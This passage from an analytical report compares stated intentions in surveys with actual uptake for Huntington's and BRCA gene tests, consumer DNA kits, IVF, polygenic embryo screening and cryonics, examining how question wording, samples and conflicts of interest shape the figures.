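About 56% of participants were optimistic that a treatment would improve symptoms within ten years, and 53% thought one would delay the start of the disease. Optimistic participants who declined the test may have been waiting until the result could be useful.

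Uncertainty seems to give people reasons both to take the test and to avoid it. Among British people who took the test and whose reasons were recorded, 70.5% said they wanted to reduce uncertainty and 57.7% wanted to plan for the future. But a person who has not taken the test can still hope to have inherited the normal gene. *Ethics in genetic counselling* argues that many people at risk want to keep that hope more than they want to know. People surveyed before a test exists are asked to imagine relief from uncertainty before they have had to give up any hope.

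### Does a no predict better than a yes?

People who said they did not intend to take the Huntington's test reportedly never took it. If this is right, surveys could reliably identify non-users even though they overstate the number of users.

*Protocol for stage 2 of the GaP study* (Langston, Johnston and colleagues, 2008) is a plan for research on Paget's disease of bone that also discusses who took the Huntington's test. It states that some people who intended to take the test did not, but that nobody who lacked the intention took it. It concludes that measuring intentions can "very accurately" identify people who will definitely not take a test.

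The protocol gives no reference for its claim about people who did not intend to take the test. The most likely source is Quaid and Morris (1993), a paper on reluctance to take the Huntington's test. The protocol cites it in the preceding sentence, which reports that fewer people took the test than had said they would. The protocol does not give the number of people who lacked the intention or the length of time they were followed, and both matter a great deal. If only 30 people lacked the intention and each had a 5% chance of taking the test anyway, the chance that none of them took it would be about one in five.

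A study of smokers related to lung cancer patients tests the idea better. For *What can interest tell us about uptake of genetic testing?* (2009), Sanderson, O'Neill and colleagues telephoned 116 of these smokers and asked whether they would take a genetic test for lung cancer risk. The researchers then offered the same people a real test over the internet and counted those who requested it and received the result.

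| Answer on the telephone | Approximate number | Took the test |
|---|---|---|
| "Definitely would" | 73 | 45% |
| Any other answer | 43 | 26% |
| Everyone | 116 | 38% |

Fewer than half of the most willing group took the test. But about 11 of the 44 people who took it had given a less definite answer, so counting only the most enthusiastic replies would have missed about a quarter of them. The study does not directly contradict the claim about Huntington's, because the less definite group probably included people who said they "probably would" take the test.

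The study also found that interest and uptake had partly different causes. People with more favourable attitudes to genetic testing were more interested in the test, but those attitudes did not predict who would take it. People who used the internet every day or had already heard of genetic testing were more likely to take it. Daily internet use presumably made the test easier to get, and people may not think about practical matters when answering a question by telephone.

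A refusal can also be temporary. In interviews for *Cancer genetic testing uptake in the primary care setting*, only two of ten people who had declined a cancer gene test said they would definitely decline again. Three asked for the test after researchers invited them to be interviewed. One man was willing to be tested until he talked to his wife, and said he had been "blown over by a very soft wind". For at least some of these people, the first refusal had more to do with their circumstances that day than with a settled objection. The sample was small, though, and people who agree to an interview may be more open to testing than others who declined.

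### Tests that can guide treatment

People have more reason to take a test if they can act on the result. Harmful variants in the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Women who carry one can have more frequent scans, take medicine that lowers their risk, or have their breasts or ovaries removed before cancer develops. A person with the Huntington's gene has no comparable options. *Uptake and impact of predictive testing* (Craufurd, Binchy and Evans) reports that more people took tests for some hereditary cancers than for Huntington's, and notes that the cancer results may help doctors plan treatment.

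Willingness to take the BRCA test appeared to predict uptake closely. Ropka, Wenzel and colleagues (2006), in *Uptake rates for breast cancer genetic testing*, reviewed 40 studies of decisions about testing. On average, 66% of people said yes to a hypothetical test and 59% took a real one.

But these averages mostly come from different people. Of the 40 studies, 25 asked only about hypothetical decisions, 14 looked only at real ones, and one covered both. Results from individual studies ranged from 20% to 96% for hypothetical tests and from 25% to 96% for real ones. The studies recruited people in different ways, and some included more people with a personal or family history of breast cancer. Whether the decision was real still made a difference after the researchers allowed for several of these differences. The similar averages therefore can't show that people did what they said they would.

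The figures are more informative next to those for other genetic tests.

| Test | Said they would take it | Took it | People in the uptake figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huntington's disease | About 55% to 80% | 17.4% | Everyone in Britain estimated to be at 50% risk |
| Lung cancer risk | 63% | 38% | The smokers who answered the survey |
| Breast cancer genes | 66% | 59% | People in studies of real decisions |

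Around two-thirds of people surveyed were willing to take each of the three tests, but uptake varied more than threefold. A forecaster with only the surveys could not have predicted that one test would have much lower uptake than the others. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that interest mostly reflects a generally positive attitude to genetic testing. If so, people may give much the same answer whatever the disease.

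The table exaggerates the difference in uptake between the Huntington's and breast cancer tests, because many people in the breast cancer studies were already at a clinic or had agreed to take part in research. At the German centre, which offers a fairer comparison, 52% of people who came for Huntington's counselling completed the test, not far below the 59% for breast cancer genes. Treatability may therefore affect who comes to a clinic more than what they decide there, although one centre is weak evidence for this.

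Uptake is higher still when cancer clinics offer a gene test as part of treatment. *Uptake and patient-related outcomes of mainstreaming genetic testing* (Manchanda, 2025) combined 29 studies of 13,219 people and found an average uptake of 91%. Almost half had ovarian cancer, and most of the others had breast cancer. The team treating the cancer offered the test, so patients did not have to see a genetics specialist first.

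All of these people already had cancer, and the result could affect their next treatment, warn them of the risk of another cancer and alert their relatives. Much like the parents of a deaf baby in Australia, they had a professional raise the subject when the decision was pressing. The offer was convenient and the result was useful, so we can't tell from the 91% how much each contributed. The figure is also weak evidence of what healthy people would do if they had to seek out a test on their own.

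### DNA kits sold to the public

Consumer DNA kits removed most of the steps between wanting a genetic test and taking one. A customer orders a kit online, posts back a tube of saliva and reads the results on a website. No doctor has to offer the test, and counselling is not compulsory.

The American company 23andMe began selling its kit in 2007 for $999 and had cut the price to $99 by the end of 2012. In 2013 the FDA ordered 23andMe to stop marketing its health reports because the company had not shown that they were accurate enough. In 2017 the agency allowed it to report on the risk of ten conditions, including Parkinson's and late-onset Alzheimer's disease, and in 2018 it added three BRCA variants. Thousands of other BRCA variants exist, so a customer without those three could still be at high risk.

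MIT Technology Review estimated in February 2019 that more than 26 million people had taken an at-home ancestry test, and that as many had bought one in 2018 as in all previous years combined. It calculated that the testing companies could have data on more than 100 million people within two years if that pace continued.

23andMe's sales slowed in 2019, and it cut about 100 jobs in January 2020, before the pandemic reached most of its customers. It had roughly 9 million customers at the start of 2019 and about 15 million when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. A non-profit led by 23andMe co-founder Anne Wojcicki bought the company for $305 million later that year.

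The bankruptcy is a poor measure of whether people wanted the kits. A person's DNA does not change, so most customers had no reason to buy a second kit, and 23andMe struggled to sell them subscriptions. It had also spent heavily on developing drugs, and in 2023 hackers obtained data on about 6.9 million customers. Cumulative uptake kept rising as the business failed, but the annual flow of new customers stalled, probably because the most curious people had already bought a kit. Privacy concerns may have put off some of the rest.

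The 26 million also isn't a measure of uptake of tests for future disease, because many customers bought a kit to learn about their ancestry or find relatives, and some kits included no health reports. Even customers who paid for health reports could avoid the most worrying ones, because 23andMe made people choose separately whether to see their results for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. The count measures how many people wanted some information from their DNA, which people want much more readily than a prediction of an incurable disease.

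### If Huntington's becomes treatable

A gene therapy called AMT-130 may soon provide evidence on how much the lack of treatment has held back Huntington's testing. It is designed to reduce production of huntingtin, the protein the faulty gene makes. Surgeons deliver it into the brain in a single operation. HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* reports that the FDA accepted an application from the manufacturer, uniQure, in November 2026 and aims to decide by 1 May 2027. uniQure (2026) has also applied for approval in Britain.

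Approval is far from certain. The trials were small, with 26 patients in the American study and 13 in the first European one. In a three-year analysis, treated patients got worse more slowly than similar patients in a separate observational study, but people who join a surgical trial may differ from others in ways the matching misses. Nexithon Technologies' *uniQure's Huntington's Gene Therapy Reaches the FDA on a Missed Endpoint* (2026) reports that the four-year results missed their main target. Bell's *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA* (2026) reports that the company decided to apply after the agency's leadership changed and the agency reversed its position. The FDA is considering accelerated approval, which would require more evidence from a larger trial.

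If the agency approves AMT-130, researchers could compare the number of predictive tests before and after approval. The disease, the test and the way people inherit the risk would be the same, so a large and lasting rise in testing would suggest that the prospect of treatment matters. The PHAROS answers give a rough idea of what to expect. The lack of treatment and the permanence of the knowledge were each a major reason not to be tested for 66% of participants. At least 32% must therefore have given both reasons, and a treatment would remove only the first. At most 34% gave the first reason but not the second.

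A small response would be harder to interpret. The trials treated people who already had symptoms, and HDBuzz notes that it is still unclear who might benefit. If only people with symptoms can get the therapy, a healthy person who tests positive will still have nothing to take. They might want to know so that doctors could watch for the first signs, but that is a weaker reason to test than preventing the disease. Some people would also refuse brain surgery. Baig and colleagues expected a major increase in demand from treatments aimed at people without symptoms, and AMT-130 may not be such a treatment.

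A rise in testing would also need checking. News of a treatment could prompt people to contact a clinic even if they do not qualify for it, and a short burst of tests might come from people who would have taken one later anyway. Doctors would probably order more tests for patients with symptoms, and a count that mixed these with predictive tests would exaggerate the rise in predictive testing. uniQure announced its promising three-year results in September 2025, so some people may have come forward well before the FDA's decision. A fair comparison would need a baseline from the years before that announcement.

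Britain may be the best place to look, because its clinics have recorded predictive tests in a consistent way for more than two decades. The two countries' regulators could also make different decisions, or decide at different times. If testing rose only where patients could get the therapy, publicity would be a less likely explanation, since families in both countries would have read the same news.

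## IVF and embryo screening

In IVF, doctors take eggs from a woman's ovaries, fertilise them with sperm in a laboratory dish and place an embryo in her womb. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived this way, was born in England on 25 July 1978. The embryos spend a few days outside the body, so a laboratory can test their genes and parents can choose between them.

People who expect the public to accept new reproductive technologies often point to IVF. *From Yuck to Yippee*, an essay in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, says public horror at IVF turned to approval after the scientist Robert Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe produced a healthy baby. It predicts that people will come to accept the genetic enhancement of children in the same way. This account of changing opinion relies on comparing polls from before and after the birth, but the two polls used different questions.

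### The polls before and after 1978

The usual evidence for the early horror is a Harris poll from 1969, the year Steptoe and Edwards announced that they had fertilised human eggs in the laboratory. According to Reason, a majority of Americans believed that producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". *Pandora's Baby*, Weber's review of Robin Marantz Henig's history of IVF, quotes a broader description of the poll, in which more than half of adults thought that IVF, artificial insemination and surrogacy were against God's will and would encourage promiscuity.

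Neither account gives the exact question or percentage. The difference between the accounts matters because artificial insemination can involve a donor's sperm, and surrogacy involves another woman's womb. If Harris asked about all three practices together, some people may have objected mainly to bringing a third person into a marriage.

Gallup interviewed Americans between 4 and 7 August 1978, less than two weeks after the first IVF birth. The Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), a collection of evidence for a US government panel, reprints the questions. Interviewers described the procedure and then offered two opinions, one that it was "not natural" and the other that it would let a husband and wife have a child they otherwise could not have. Harris questioned 1,501 American women in the same week.

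| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harris, United States, 1969 | Whether it was against God's will | More than half said it was |
| Gallup, United States, August 1978 | Whether it was unnatural or a welcome help to childless couples | 60% in favour, 27% opposed |
| Harris, American women, August 1978 | Whether they approved of the procedure | 52% approved, 24% disapproved |
| Harris, American women, August 1978 | Whether married couples who could not otherwise have children should be able to use it | 85% said they should |
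| Morgan, Australia, July 1981 | Whether they approved of it for married couples who could not have children | 77% approved |

The two Harris results from 1978 came from the same women, and the gap between them shows that at least 33% thought married couples should have access to IVF without saying they approved of it. Religious objections did not always lead to opposition either. The Catholic Church had called IVF illicit, but 56% of Catholics in Gallup's poll favoured it and half said they would use it themselves. Some people who told Harris in 1969 that IVF was against God's will may still have wanted childless couples to be able to try it.

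Weber also says "the same poll" found in 1978 that 60% of adults thought IVF should be available to anyone who wanted it. But the 60% appears to be Gallup's figure, and Gallup asked only about a husband and wife. When Harris asked about other people, only 22% of the women would have let single women who could not have children use IVF, and 11% would have allowed it for lesbians or homosexuals.

The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that opposes engineering the genes of future children, argues that commentators have rewritten this history. It says people reacted to the first birth with fascination and approval, so IVF is a poor precedent for a technology winning over a hostile public. The Center has as much at stake here as Reason, since both use IVF to argue about designer babies.

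Some evidence from the time supports the Center. The sociologist Bernard Barber told the Ethics Advisory Board that early concern about Steptoe and Edwards's work had been limited to "small and knowledgeable elites". Time's *The First Test-Tube Baby*, written just before the birth, reported that the 1969 announcement had drawn criticism, particularly from conservative churchmen. If most people had barely thought about IVF, they had no settled opinion to reverse.

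In Britain, some of the public anxiety about IVF seems to have come after the first IVF birth in 1978. *‘Now She’s Just an Ordinary Baby’*, a history of the newspaper coverage, finds that the press was celebratory that year. *Looking into the Test Tube*, a companion history of television, places public fears about the technology in the 1980s debates over embryo research.

The Center is right that most Americans viewed IVF favourably as soon as pollsters asked them about a real baby. But its evidence cannot show what the same people would have said a month earlier. The birth may well have changed minds, because many people were worried about safety. Even after it, 63% of the women in Harris's poll wanted to prohibit IVF until further tests had shown whether it caused birth defects. The polls cannot measure how much opinion changed, because that would require asking the same question before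 and after the birth.

### How approval changed later

Changes in opinion are better documented in Australia, because the Morgan polling company asked about IVF there for two decades. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) reports 14 surveys of about 1,000 people each. Approval of IVF for infertile married couples was 77% in July 1981 and fell eight points the following year, possibly because of publicity about discarded embryos. It averaged 75% in the surveys from July 1982 to January 1997 and 86% in the 2000 and 2001 surveys.

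The series began three years after Louise Brown's birth, so it cannot show whether opinion reversed suddenly around that time. It does show that approval could fall after IVF had first succeeded, and that much of the eventual gain took many years. The survey question was also about a sympathetic use of IVF, helping married couples who could not have children, and people were slower to accept other uses of reproductive technology. In 1993, 18% approved of access to donor sperm for single women and 7% approved of it for lesbians. By October 2000 those figures had risen to 38% and 31%. In 1993, 30% approved of commercial surrogacy, about the same as the 32% who had approved of surrogacy in 1982.

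*High and growing disapproval of sex-selection technology in Australia* found that in both 2007 and 2016, about two-thirds of respondents disapproved of using IVF to choose a child's sex. The share who strongly disapproved rose from 31% to 40%. IVF was commonplace by 2016, but familiarity with it had not made Australians more comfortable with this use, so they evidently judged the purpose separately from the technique.

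In recent American polls, a difference in wording could easily be mistaken for a change in opinion. In May 2024, Gallup found that 82% of Americans called IVF morally acceptable, though only 49% said the same of destroying leftover embryos. AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024) found the following month that about six in ten favoured protecting access, and many of the rest took neither side. In a 2025 poll conducted for an organisation that promotes other fertility treatments, and reported by the anti-abortion group Live Action, 59% had a favourable opinion of IVF. Compared with the 60% recorded in 1978, approval appears to have risen greatly if measured by Gallup's 82%, but not at all if measured by the 2025 poll.

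### From approval to births

Far fewer people use IVF than approve of it. RealClearReligion's *Americans Approve Of IVF, But Divided Over Embryo Destruction* (2024) cites official figures showing that IVF accounts for around 2% of American births, or almost 100,000 babies a year. The United States has roughly 3.6 million births a year, so 100,000 would be closer to 3%.

IVF's share of births measures babies born in a given year, not how many people have ever tried IVF. It leaves out the many people whose treatment failed. Kiefer (2003), in *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization*, put a couple's chance of conceiving at only about one in four. Success rates have improved since, but counting births still misses some users.

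The main reason for the gap is that most couples do not need IVF. In 1978, Gallup asked people to suppose that they were married, wanted a child and could not have one, and 53% were willing to use IVF. Forecasting uptake from that figure also requires an estimate of how many people would ever be in that position.

Enough was known in 1978 to attempt one. Time reported that as many as 10% of married American women who wanted to bear children could not, and that possibly a third of these had blocked tubes that surgeons could not repair. Those women were the obvious candidates for IVF, which bypasses the tubes. A forecaster could have multiplied the figures:

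10% unable to have a child × one-third with blocked tubes × 53% willing = about 1.8%

The calculated figure is close to IVF's present share of births, but partly by luck. IVF now treats many other causes of infertility, which increases its use, while cost and failed treatment reduce the number of births. The calculation also gives a share of married women rather than of babies. Even so, it comes much closer than the 53% alone because it starts with the people who had a reason to use IVF.

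Even people who need help and are willing to use IVF may prefer another route. In Harris's 1978 survey, 48% of women would have considered IVF if they could not have a baby. Asked which route they would prefer, 57% chose adoption, 21% chose IVF and 16% had no preference. Only slightly more of the women who had already had trouble conceiving because of a problem of their own, 55%, would consider IVF.

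Price and funding then determine how many of the people willing to use IVF can do so. In the United States a cycle usually costs well over $10,000, and many insurance plans do not cover it. Australia introduced public funding specifically for IVF in 1990, and Kovacs and colleagues reported in 2003 that nearly two in every 100 Australian babies were conceived by IVF. The American share was only around that level two decades later. The countries differ in other ways, such as how late people start families, so funding may explain only part of Australia's lead. Public approval is unlikely to explain much of it, since most people in both countries had favoured IVF since the first polls after Louise Brown's birth.

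### Choosing between embryos

Clinics can test IVF embryos for diseases caused by a single faulty gene, such as cystic fibrosis. Polygenic screening covers conditions and traits that many genes influence, including heart disease, schizophrenia, height and intelligence. A laboratory looks at many places where people's DNA differs. At each one, it counts the embryo's copies of a variant (none, one or two) and multiplies that number by the variant's estimated effect. The sum of the results is a polygenic score, which parents can use to rank their embryos.

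The scores are weak predictors for an individual child. Upbringing and chance also matter, and the scores are less accurate for people without European ancestry. Embryos from the same parents tend to be genetically similar, so the best of a small group may have only a slight advantage over the others.

Some people wanted to choose their children's characteristics long before it was possible. In Harris's 1978 poll, 27% of women said they would want to pick out their baby's characteristics before birth, and 69% said they would not. Later surveys asked about different techniques. March of Dimes/Harris Research's *America* (1992) asked about scientists changing human cells. Johnson (2005), in *Survey*, reported attitudes to testing IVF embryos. A 2016 STAT-Harvard poll asked whether changing the genes of unborn babies should be legal. Furrer and colleagues surveyed 1,435 American adults about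 choosing embryos by polygenic score.

| Survey | What people judged | In favour for disease | In favour for traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| March of Dimes/Harris Research, 1992 | Changing cells to affect what children inherit | 84% (fatal disease) | 42% (intelligence) |
| Johnson, 2005 | Testing IVF embryos | About two-thirds (fatal disease) | Under 30% (intelligence or strength) |
| STAT-Harvard, 2016 | Making it legal to change unborn babies' genes | 26% (serious disease) | 11% (intelligence or physical traits) |
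| Furrer and colleagues, 2024 | Choosing embryos by polygenic score | 77% (physical health) | 36% (behavioural traits) |

In every survey, support was at least twice as high for preventing disease as for choosing traits. The level of support depended too much on what each survey asked to show a trend. The low figures for 2016 may reflect the phrase "unborn babies", the question about legality or unease about gene editing, so they are poor evidence that Americans turned against the idea and then changed their minds again.

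Furrer and colleagues found that 72% of the people they surveyed approved of polygenic screening overall, 10% disapproved and the rest were ambivalent. 82% would have been at least slightly interested in using it if they were already having IVF. At least a tenth of respondents were therefore interested without saying that they approved, but "slightly interested" is a very low bar and many of those people were probably undecided.

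Approval also depended on whether people had just been thinking about the drawbacks. In a separate sample of 192 people, Furrer and colleagues showed a list of 13 concerns, including false expectations about the child, eugenics and inequality, to some respondents at the start of the survey and to others at the end. Approval was 71% among people who saw the list last and 43% among those who saw it first. Those who saw it first were much more likely to be undecided (43% versus 19%) but only slightly more likely to disapprove (14% versus 10%). The sample was small, and some people may have taken the list as a hint about the right answer, but the size of the gap suggests that many had approved without much thought.

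Meyer and colleagues (2023) asked Americans about a more controversial purpose, improving a child's educational prospects. Some 38% said they were more likely than not to use embryo screening for this, and 28% said the same of gene editing. In the STAT-Harvard survey, only 11% said that changing a baby's genes for intelligence or physical traits should be legal. The surveys used different questions and samples and were several years apart, so they don't show that most people willing to use gene editing would also vote to ban it. But they suggest that willingness to use a technology may sometimes exceed approval of it, perhaps because parents want an advantage for their own child that they would rather other parents did not have.

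Meyer and colleagues also tested social influence. They randomly assigned respondents to be told that either 90% or 10% of people used the service, so a difference in willingness between the two groups could be attributed to the figure they were given. Both figures are higher than is currently possible in the United States, because embryo screening requires IVF, which accounts for only 2% to 3% of American births. The test is therefore more relevant to how people might respond once screening is common than to whether it will become common.

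### How many people could use screening

American companies already sell polygenic screening, but for now the number of IVF patients limits its use. Even if every IVF birth in the United States involved a screened embryo, that would be only about 100,000 babies a year. Applying the 82% from Furrer and colleagues to IVF families gives at most 82,000, and that 82% includes many people who were only slightly interested.

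The same survey could support a far larger forecast. Asked about having IVF specifically to get the screening, 30% of respondents said they would probably or definitely consider it, and 46% said they probably or definitely would not. If 30% of American births happened this way, that would be about 1.1 million a year, roughly eleven times the present number of IVF births. Clinics would need an enormous expansion to handle that many patients, and people who say they would consider IVF have not committed to weeks of injections and an operation to collect the eggs.

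The amounts people say they would pay also support the lower forecast. Among respondents who were at least slightly interested, the median amount they would spend on screening was $1,000, assuming somebody else had covered the IVF. A couple who can conceive without help would also have to pay for the IVF, which costs more than ten times as much. If IVF became much cheaper and easier, the limit on uptake would rise and the 30% figure would become more relevant.

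Sales figures from screening companies need the same care as counts of cosmetic procedures. One couple may test several embryos, so counting embryos overstates the number of families. Many clinics also check embryos for missing or extra chromosomes, and a total that includes those tests is a poor measure of demand for polygenic scores. The most useful measure would be the share of IVF patients with at least two usable embryos who paid for polygenic results. Patients with only one usable embryo can learn its score but have no other to choose.

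## Cryonics

Cryonics providers freeze people after legal death in the hope of reviving them. Fertility clinics already freeze and thaw embryos. The Cryonics Society's *FutureNews* (2026), a news page from an advocacy group, quotes a BBC report of a baby born from an embryo that had been frozen for more than 30 years. But an embryo is a tiny cluster of cells when it is frozen, and nobody has frozen and revived a whole person.

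Smithsonian Magazine describes the procedure at Alcor, one of the two large American providers. A team may wait near a dying member for up to a week. Once the member is legally dead, the team moves the body to an ice bath and replaces the blood with a solution that protects the organs. At Alcor's building in Arizona, staff add chemicals that prevent ice crystals, cool the body to −196°C and store it in liquid nitrogen. Cooling a body that far can crack its organs, because different tissues shrink at different rates. Tomorrow Biostasis, a Berlin company, is testing a tank that keeps whole bodies at about −140°C to reduce cracking.

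Nobody has ever been revived after cryonic preservation (Fortune, 2024). Scientists have recovered a rabbit's brain in near-perfect condition and restored normal function to thawed pieces of human brain tissue. Holger Reinsch, who heads a low-temperature research centre in Dresden, told Fortune that reviving a person was still a remote prospect.

According to the Cryonics Society, preservation costs about $200,000 for a whole body or $80,000 for the head alone. The Cryonics Institute, the other large American provider, charges as little as $28,000 for a whole body. Life insurance can cover the bill, so a young member may pay a modest monthly premium. Prospective customers can't ask former patients how it went, as people considering laser eye surgery can, because no one has been revived.

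### How many people have signed up

Alcor counts people as members only once they have completed their legal and financial arrangements. It had 1,287 members at the end of 2019 and 1,397 at the end of 2021. CryoComparisons, an unsigned website, gives a more recent figure of 1,442. However, the Cryonics Society had already reported by October 2024 that Alcor had passed 1,500 members. The two figures probably include different types of member, though membership may have fallen since then.

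The Cryonics Institute (2024) reported 2,255 members and 264 human patients, its word for people in storage, on 1 December 2024. The membership figure seems to include the patients, since subtracting them leaves 1,991, close to the 1,995 members that CryoComparisons lists. Wikiwand's *Cryonics Institute*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, gives a newer total of 2,322 members and states that this includes the 278 people preserved.

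| Provider | Living members | People preserved | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcor | 1,442 | 248 | After December 2024 |
| Cryonics Institute | 2,044 | 278 | 2026 |
| Tomorrow Biostasis | More than 750 | 20 | After December 2024 |

The total is about 4,200 living members and 550 people preserved, not counting a few smaller providers. The newest figures come from weak sources, but cryonics would still be by far the least used of the eight technologies even if those figures were far off.

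### From 6% to 15 million

About 3,100 people worldwide had made arrangements for cryonic preservation when Gillett and colleagues surveyed American internet users in July 2020. Of the 1,478 who gave valid answers, 20% said they were interested but had not signed up, and 6% said they intended to be preserved. Of those who intended to be preserved, 81% had taken no steps to formalise the decision, such as telling their family or making a will.

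If the 6% held for all American adults, the gap between intentions and arrangements would be enormous:

258 million adults × 6% = about 15 million people

15 million ÷ 3,100 = about 5,000

Gillett and colleagues get a higher ratio, 6,774, mostly because they also apply the 6% to children. Both calculations compare Americans who intended to be preserved with people worldwide who had made arrangements. About 70% of the members in an archived Cryonics Institute list by country were American. If that share applied to all 3,100 people with arrangements, the ratio for American adults would be about 7,000.

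The 6% is much too unreliable to support such a calculation. The researchers recruited through the classified-advertising site Craigslist and offered a chance to win a $100 gift card. The body of the advertisement mentioned "brain freezing", so people who found the idea intriguing had more reason to take part. The respondents were younger and poorer than the general population. The study's authors have ties to the European Biostasis Foundation, a cryonics organisation that also supplied the board that approved the study. The questionnaire began by describing how preservation works in an ideal case, without giving a price or saying outright that nobody had been revived.

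Respondents also gave up nothing by answering, and finishing the survey entered them in the prize draw whether or not they had thought about their answers. They could choose burial, cremation or cryopreservation for their bodies. If one respondent in ten had picked among the three at random, that alone would have put about 3% of the sample in the cryopreservation group, half of everyone who chose it. Gillett and colleagues cite a 2019 YouGov survey in which 3% chose body preservation, so a different sample was enough to halve the figure.

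The table shows how the gap changes with the group of respondents.

| Respondents scaled up to all US adults | Implied number of people | Multiple of 3,100 |
|---|---|---|
| The 6% who intended to be preserved | 15 million | 5,000 |
| The 3% in the YouGov survey | 7.7 million | 2,500 |
| Those in the 6% who had taken some step | 2.9 million | 950 |
| A single respondent out of 1,478 | 175,000 | 56 |

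No survey of this size could measure the gap. As the last row shows, one joke or mistaken click, scaled up to the whole country, represents 56 times as many people as had made arrangements worldwide. The third row is based on only about 17 people, some of whom may have done no more than mention cryonics to a relative. Much of the 5,000-fold gap could therefore come from the sample and from careless answers, though we cannot tell from the survey exactly how much. The gap does not mean that 15 million people made a plan and failed to carry it out.

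Surveys in Switzerland and Germany also found that about 20% of people were interested. In *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation*, Rodrigues dos Santos, Montazeri and colleagues (2026) surveyed 249 adults and found that 20.1% were interested or had already signed up. They cite a German survey in which 22% were open to the idea. The Swiss researchers work for Tomorrow Biostasis or its partner foundation, and they introduced the subject with almost the same description as the American survey. They conclude that interest is stable, because the results were similar even though 75% of Americans had heard of cryonics, compared with 53% of the Swiss and 47% of Germans. But if knowing about cryonics makes so little difference, many people may have been reacting to a description they had just read.

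### Hanson's 10,000-fold gap

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Cryonics Chances*, estimates that potential customers outnumber actual ones by about 10,000 to one. He divides 5% of the world's 8 billion people by about 4,000 customers, but this gives 100,000, ten times the published figure.

The 5% is a guess. Hanson reports that about 30% of his followers and 10% of his undergraduates say cryonics makes sense for them, and he allows for less interest among everyone else. The larger problem is that the 8 billion people in the denominator include children, people who have never heard of cryonics, and people who could not afford it or live far from any provider. Few of the 8 billion have had a realistic chance to sign up, so the fact that they haven't is weak evidence of what they want.

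High-income countries have roughly a billion adults. If 5% of them want cryonics, that is 50 million people, or 12,500 for each customer. If only half of those adults have heard of cryonics, the ratio falls to about 6,000. This more reasonable population base happens to give a result around Hanson's published figure and close to the 5,000 from the American survey. The agreement adds little confidence, because both calculations depend on an uncertain estimate that 5% or 6% of people want the service.

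### Doubt that it works

The most obvious reason not to sign up for cryonics is that it will probably fail. Hanson broke success into eight steps and ran polls asking for the chance of each one, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. A customer has to die somewhere a team can reach in time, and the team has to preserve the brain well enough to keep the information in it. The organisation then has to last until an advanced civilisation exists and chooses to revive the customer. The last two steps are that the new life is decent and that the customer values it enough now to pay for it.

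Respondents were most pessimistic about the cryonics organisation lasting long enough, with a median estimate of 2.7%. They put the chance of preserving enough information at 8.7%. Their median estimate for every step succeeding was about 0.1%, but multiplying their answers for the separate steps gives a figure roughly 60 times lower. Respondents evidently found it hard to keep such small probabilities consistent.

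If cryonics has a 0.1% chance of working, paying $80,000 for it is equivalent to spending $80 million per person revived. American government agencies usually value preventing a death at somewhat more than $10 million, so someone who thinks the chance is that low has a good reason to decline. At a 5% chance, the figure is $1.6 million, which looks like a bargain to anyone who would value a revived life as much as an ordinary one. About 14% of Hanson's respondents put the chance above 5%. Doubt could therefore explain why most people decline, but it couldn't explain why so few people with higher estimates sign up.

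In Gillett's survey, 44% agreed that there was a good chance cryopreservation would work. Only 15.7% of the Swiss respondents thought so, yet about 20% of respondents in each country were interested in it. Within each survey, people who expected it to work were more interested, so confidence seems to matter. But the 44% is hard to reconcile with the tiny number of cryonics members, and many people may have agreed without thinking hard about it.

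### What doctors think

*Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) surveyed 334 American physicians in October 2025. About 28% found it plausible that preservation could allow some form of revival, and 47% found it implausible.

In the survey, researchers asked physicians to imagine a patient preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, with scans and biopsies showing that the brain was intact down to the connections between its cells. The main result was a median estimate of 25.5% for the chance that the brain still held enough information about memory and personality for revival to be possible, even in the distant future. This estimate mostly covers one of Hanson's eight steps, under nearly perfect conditions. The Cryonics Society wrongly describes it as a 25% chance of eventual revival.

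The research has close ties to cryonics. Emil Kendziorra belongs to the European Biostasis Foundation and worked on the American and Swiss public surveys. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book arguing that society should abolish death. The researchers recruited physicians through an online platform and paid them $28 or $43 each. They named the subject in the invitation, which may have attracted doctors who were already curious. In an earlier survey by the same three researchers, *What are memories made of?* (2025), neuroscientists' median estimate for a similar question was 40%.

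Practitioners are more hopeful about the technology needed for revival. *Why I'm not trying to freeze and revive a mouse* reports that they gave each of two methods, repair by molecular machines and copying the brain into a computer, a 50% to 60% chance of ever being able to revive anyone preserved by 2025. They were told to ignore every other way that preservation might fail.

About 71% of the physicians would allow a dying patient to take a drug that prevents blood clots, so that the preserving chemicals can reach the brain. Asked about a patient choosing preservation, 49% were comfortable with it and 30% were not. But tolerating a patient's choice is much weaker support than recommending it. Doctors had raised gene tests with the cancer patients who took them in such large numbers, whereas most people will never hear a doctor suggest cryonics.

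Among the people Gillett surveyed, 29% named the lack of recommendations from scientists and doctors as one of the biggest problems with cryonics. But a doctor's recommendation ranked below a lower price and relatives signing up among the things that would persuade them to join. Respondents may underestimate its effect, since most had never discussed cryonics with a doctor and had to imagine doing so.

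### Cost and paperwork

In the same survey, 39% said they had not signed up because cryonics was too expensive, and 37% would be significantly more likely to join if it cost the same as cremation. But 40% guessed a price below $25,000, which is less than providers typically charge. Many of those who found cryonics too expensive may therefore have underestimated its price.

Membership figures suggest that price alone isn't holding back a large group of customers. The Cryonics Institute's cheapest whole-body price is about one-seventh of the usual $200,000, but the institute has only about 40% more living members than Alcor. The services differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of price. In late 2026 Tomorrow Biostasis advertised 50 memberships on its website, Tomorrow.bio, at half the usual fee for life, and reported that they had sold out. A discount can clearly attract some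 people, but 50 memberships are very few compared with a gap of millions.

Joining can also be difficult. A reader of Hanson's essay said they tried for several months to join Alcor from Britain, but gave up because of the paperwork and because they could not get the right life insurance. In Gillett's survey, 23% said that signing up was too complex or that they did not know how.

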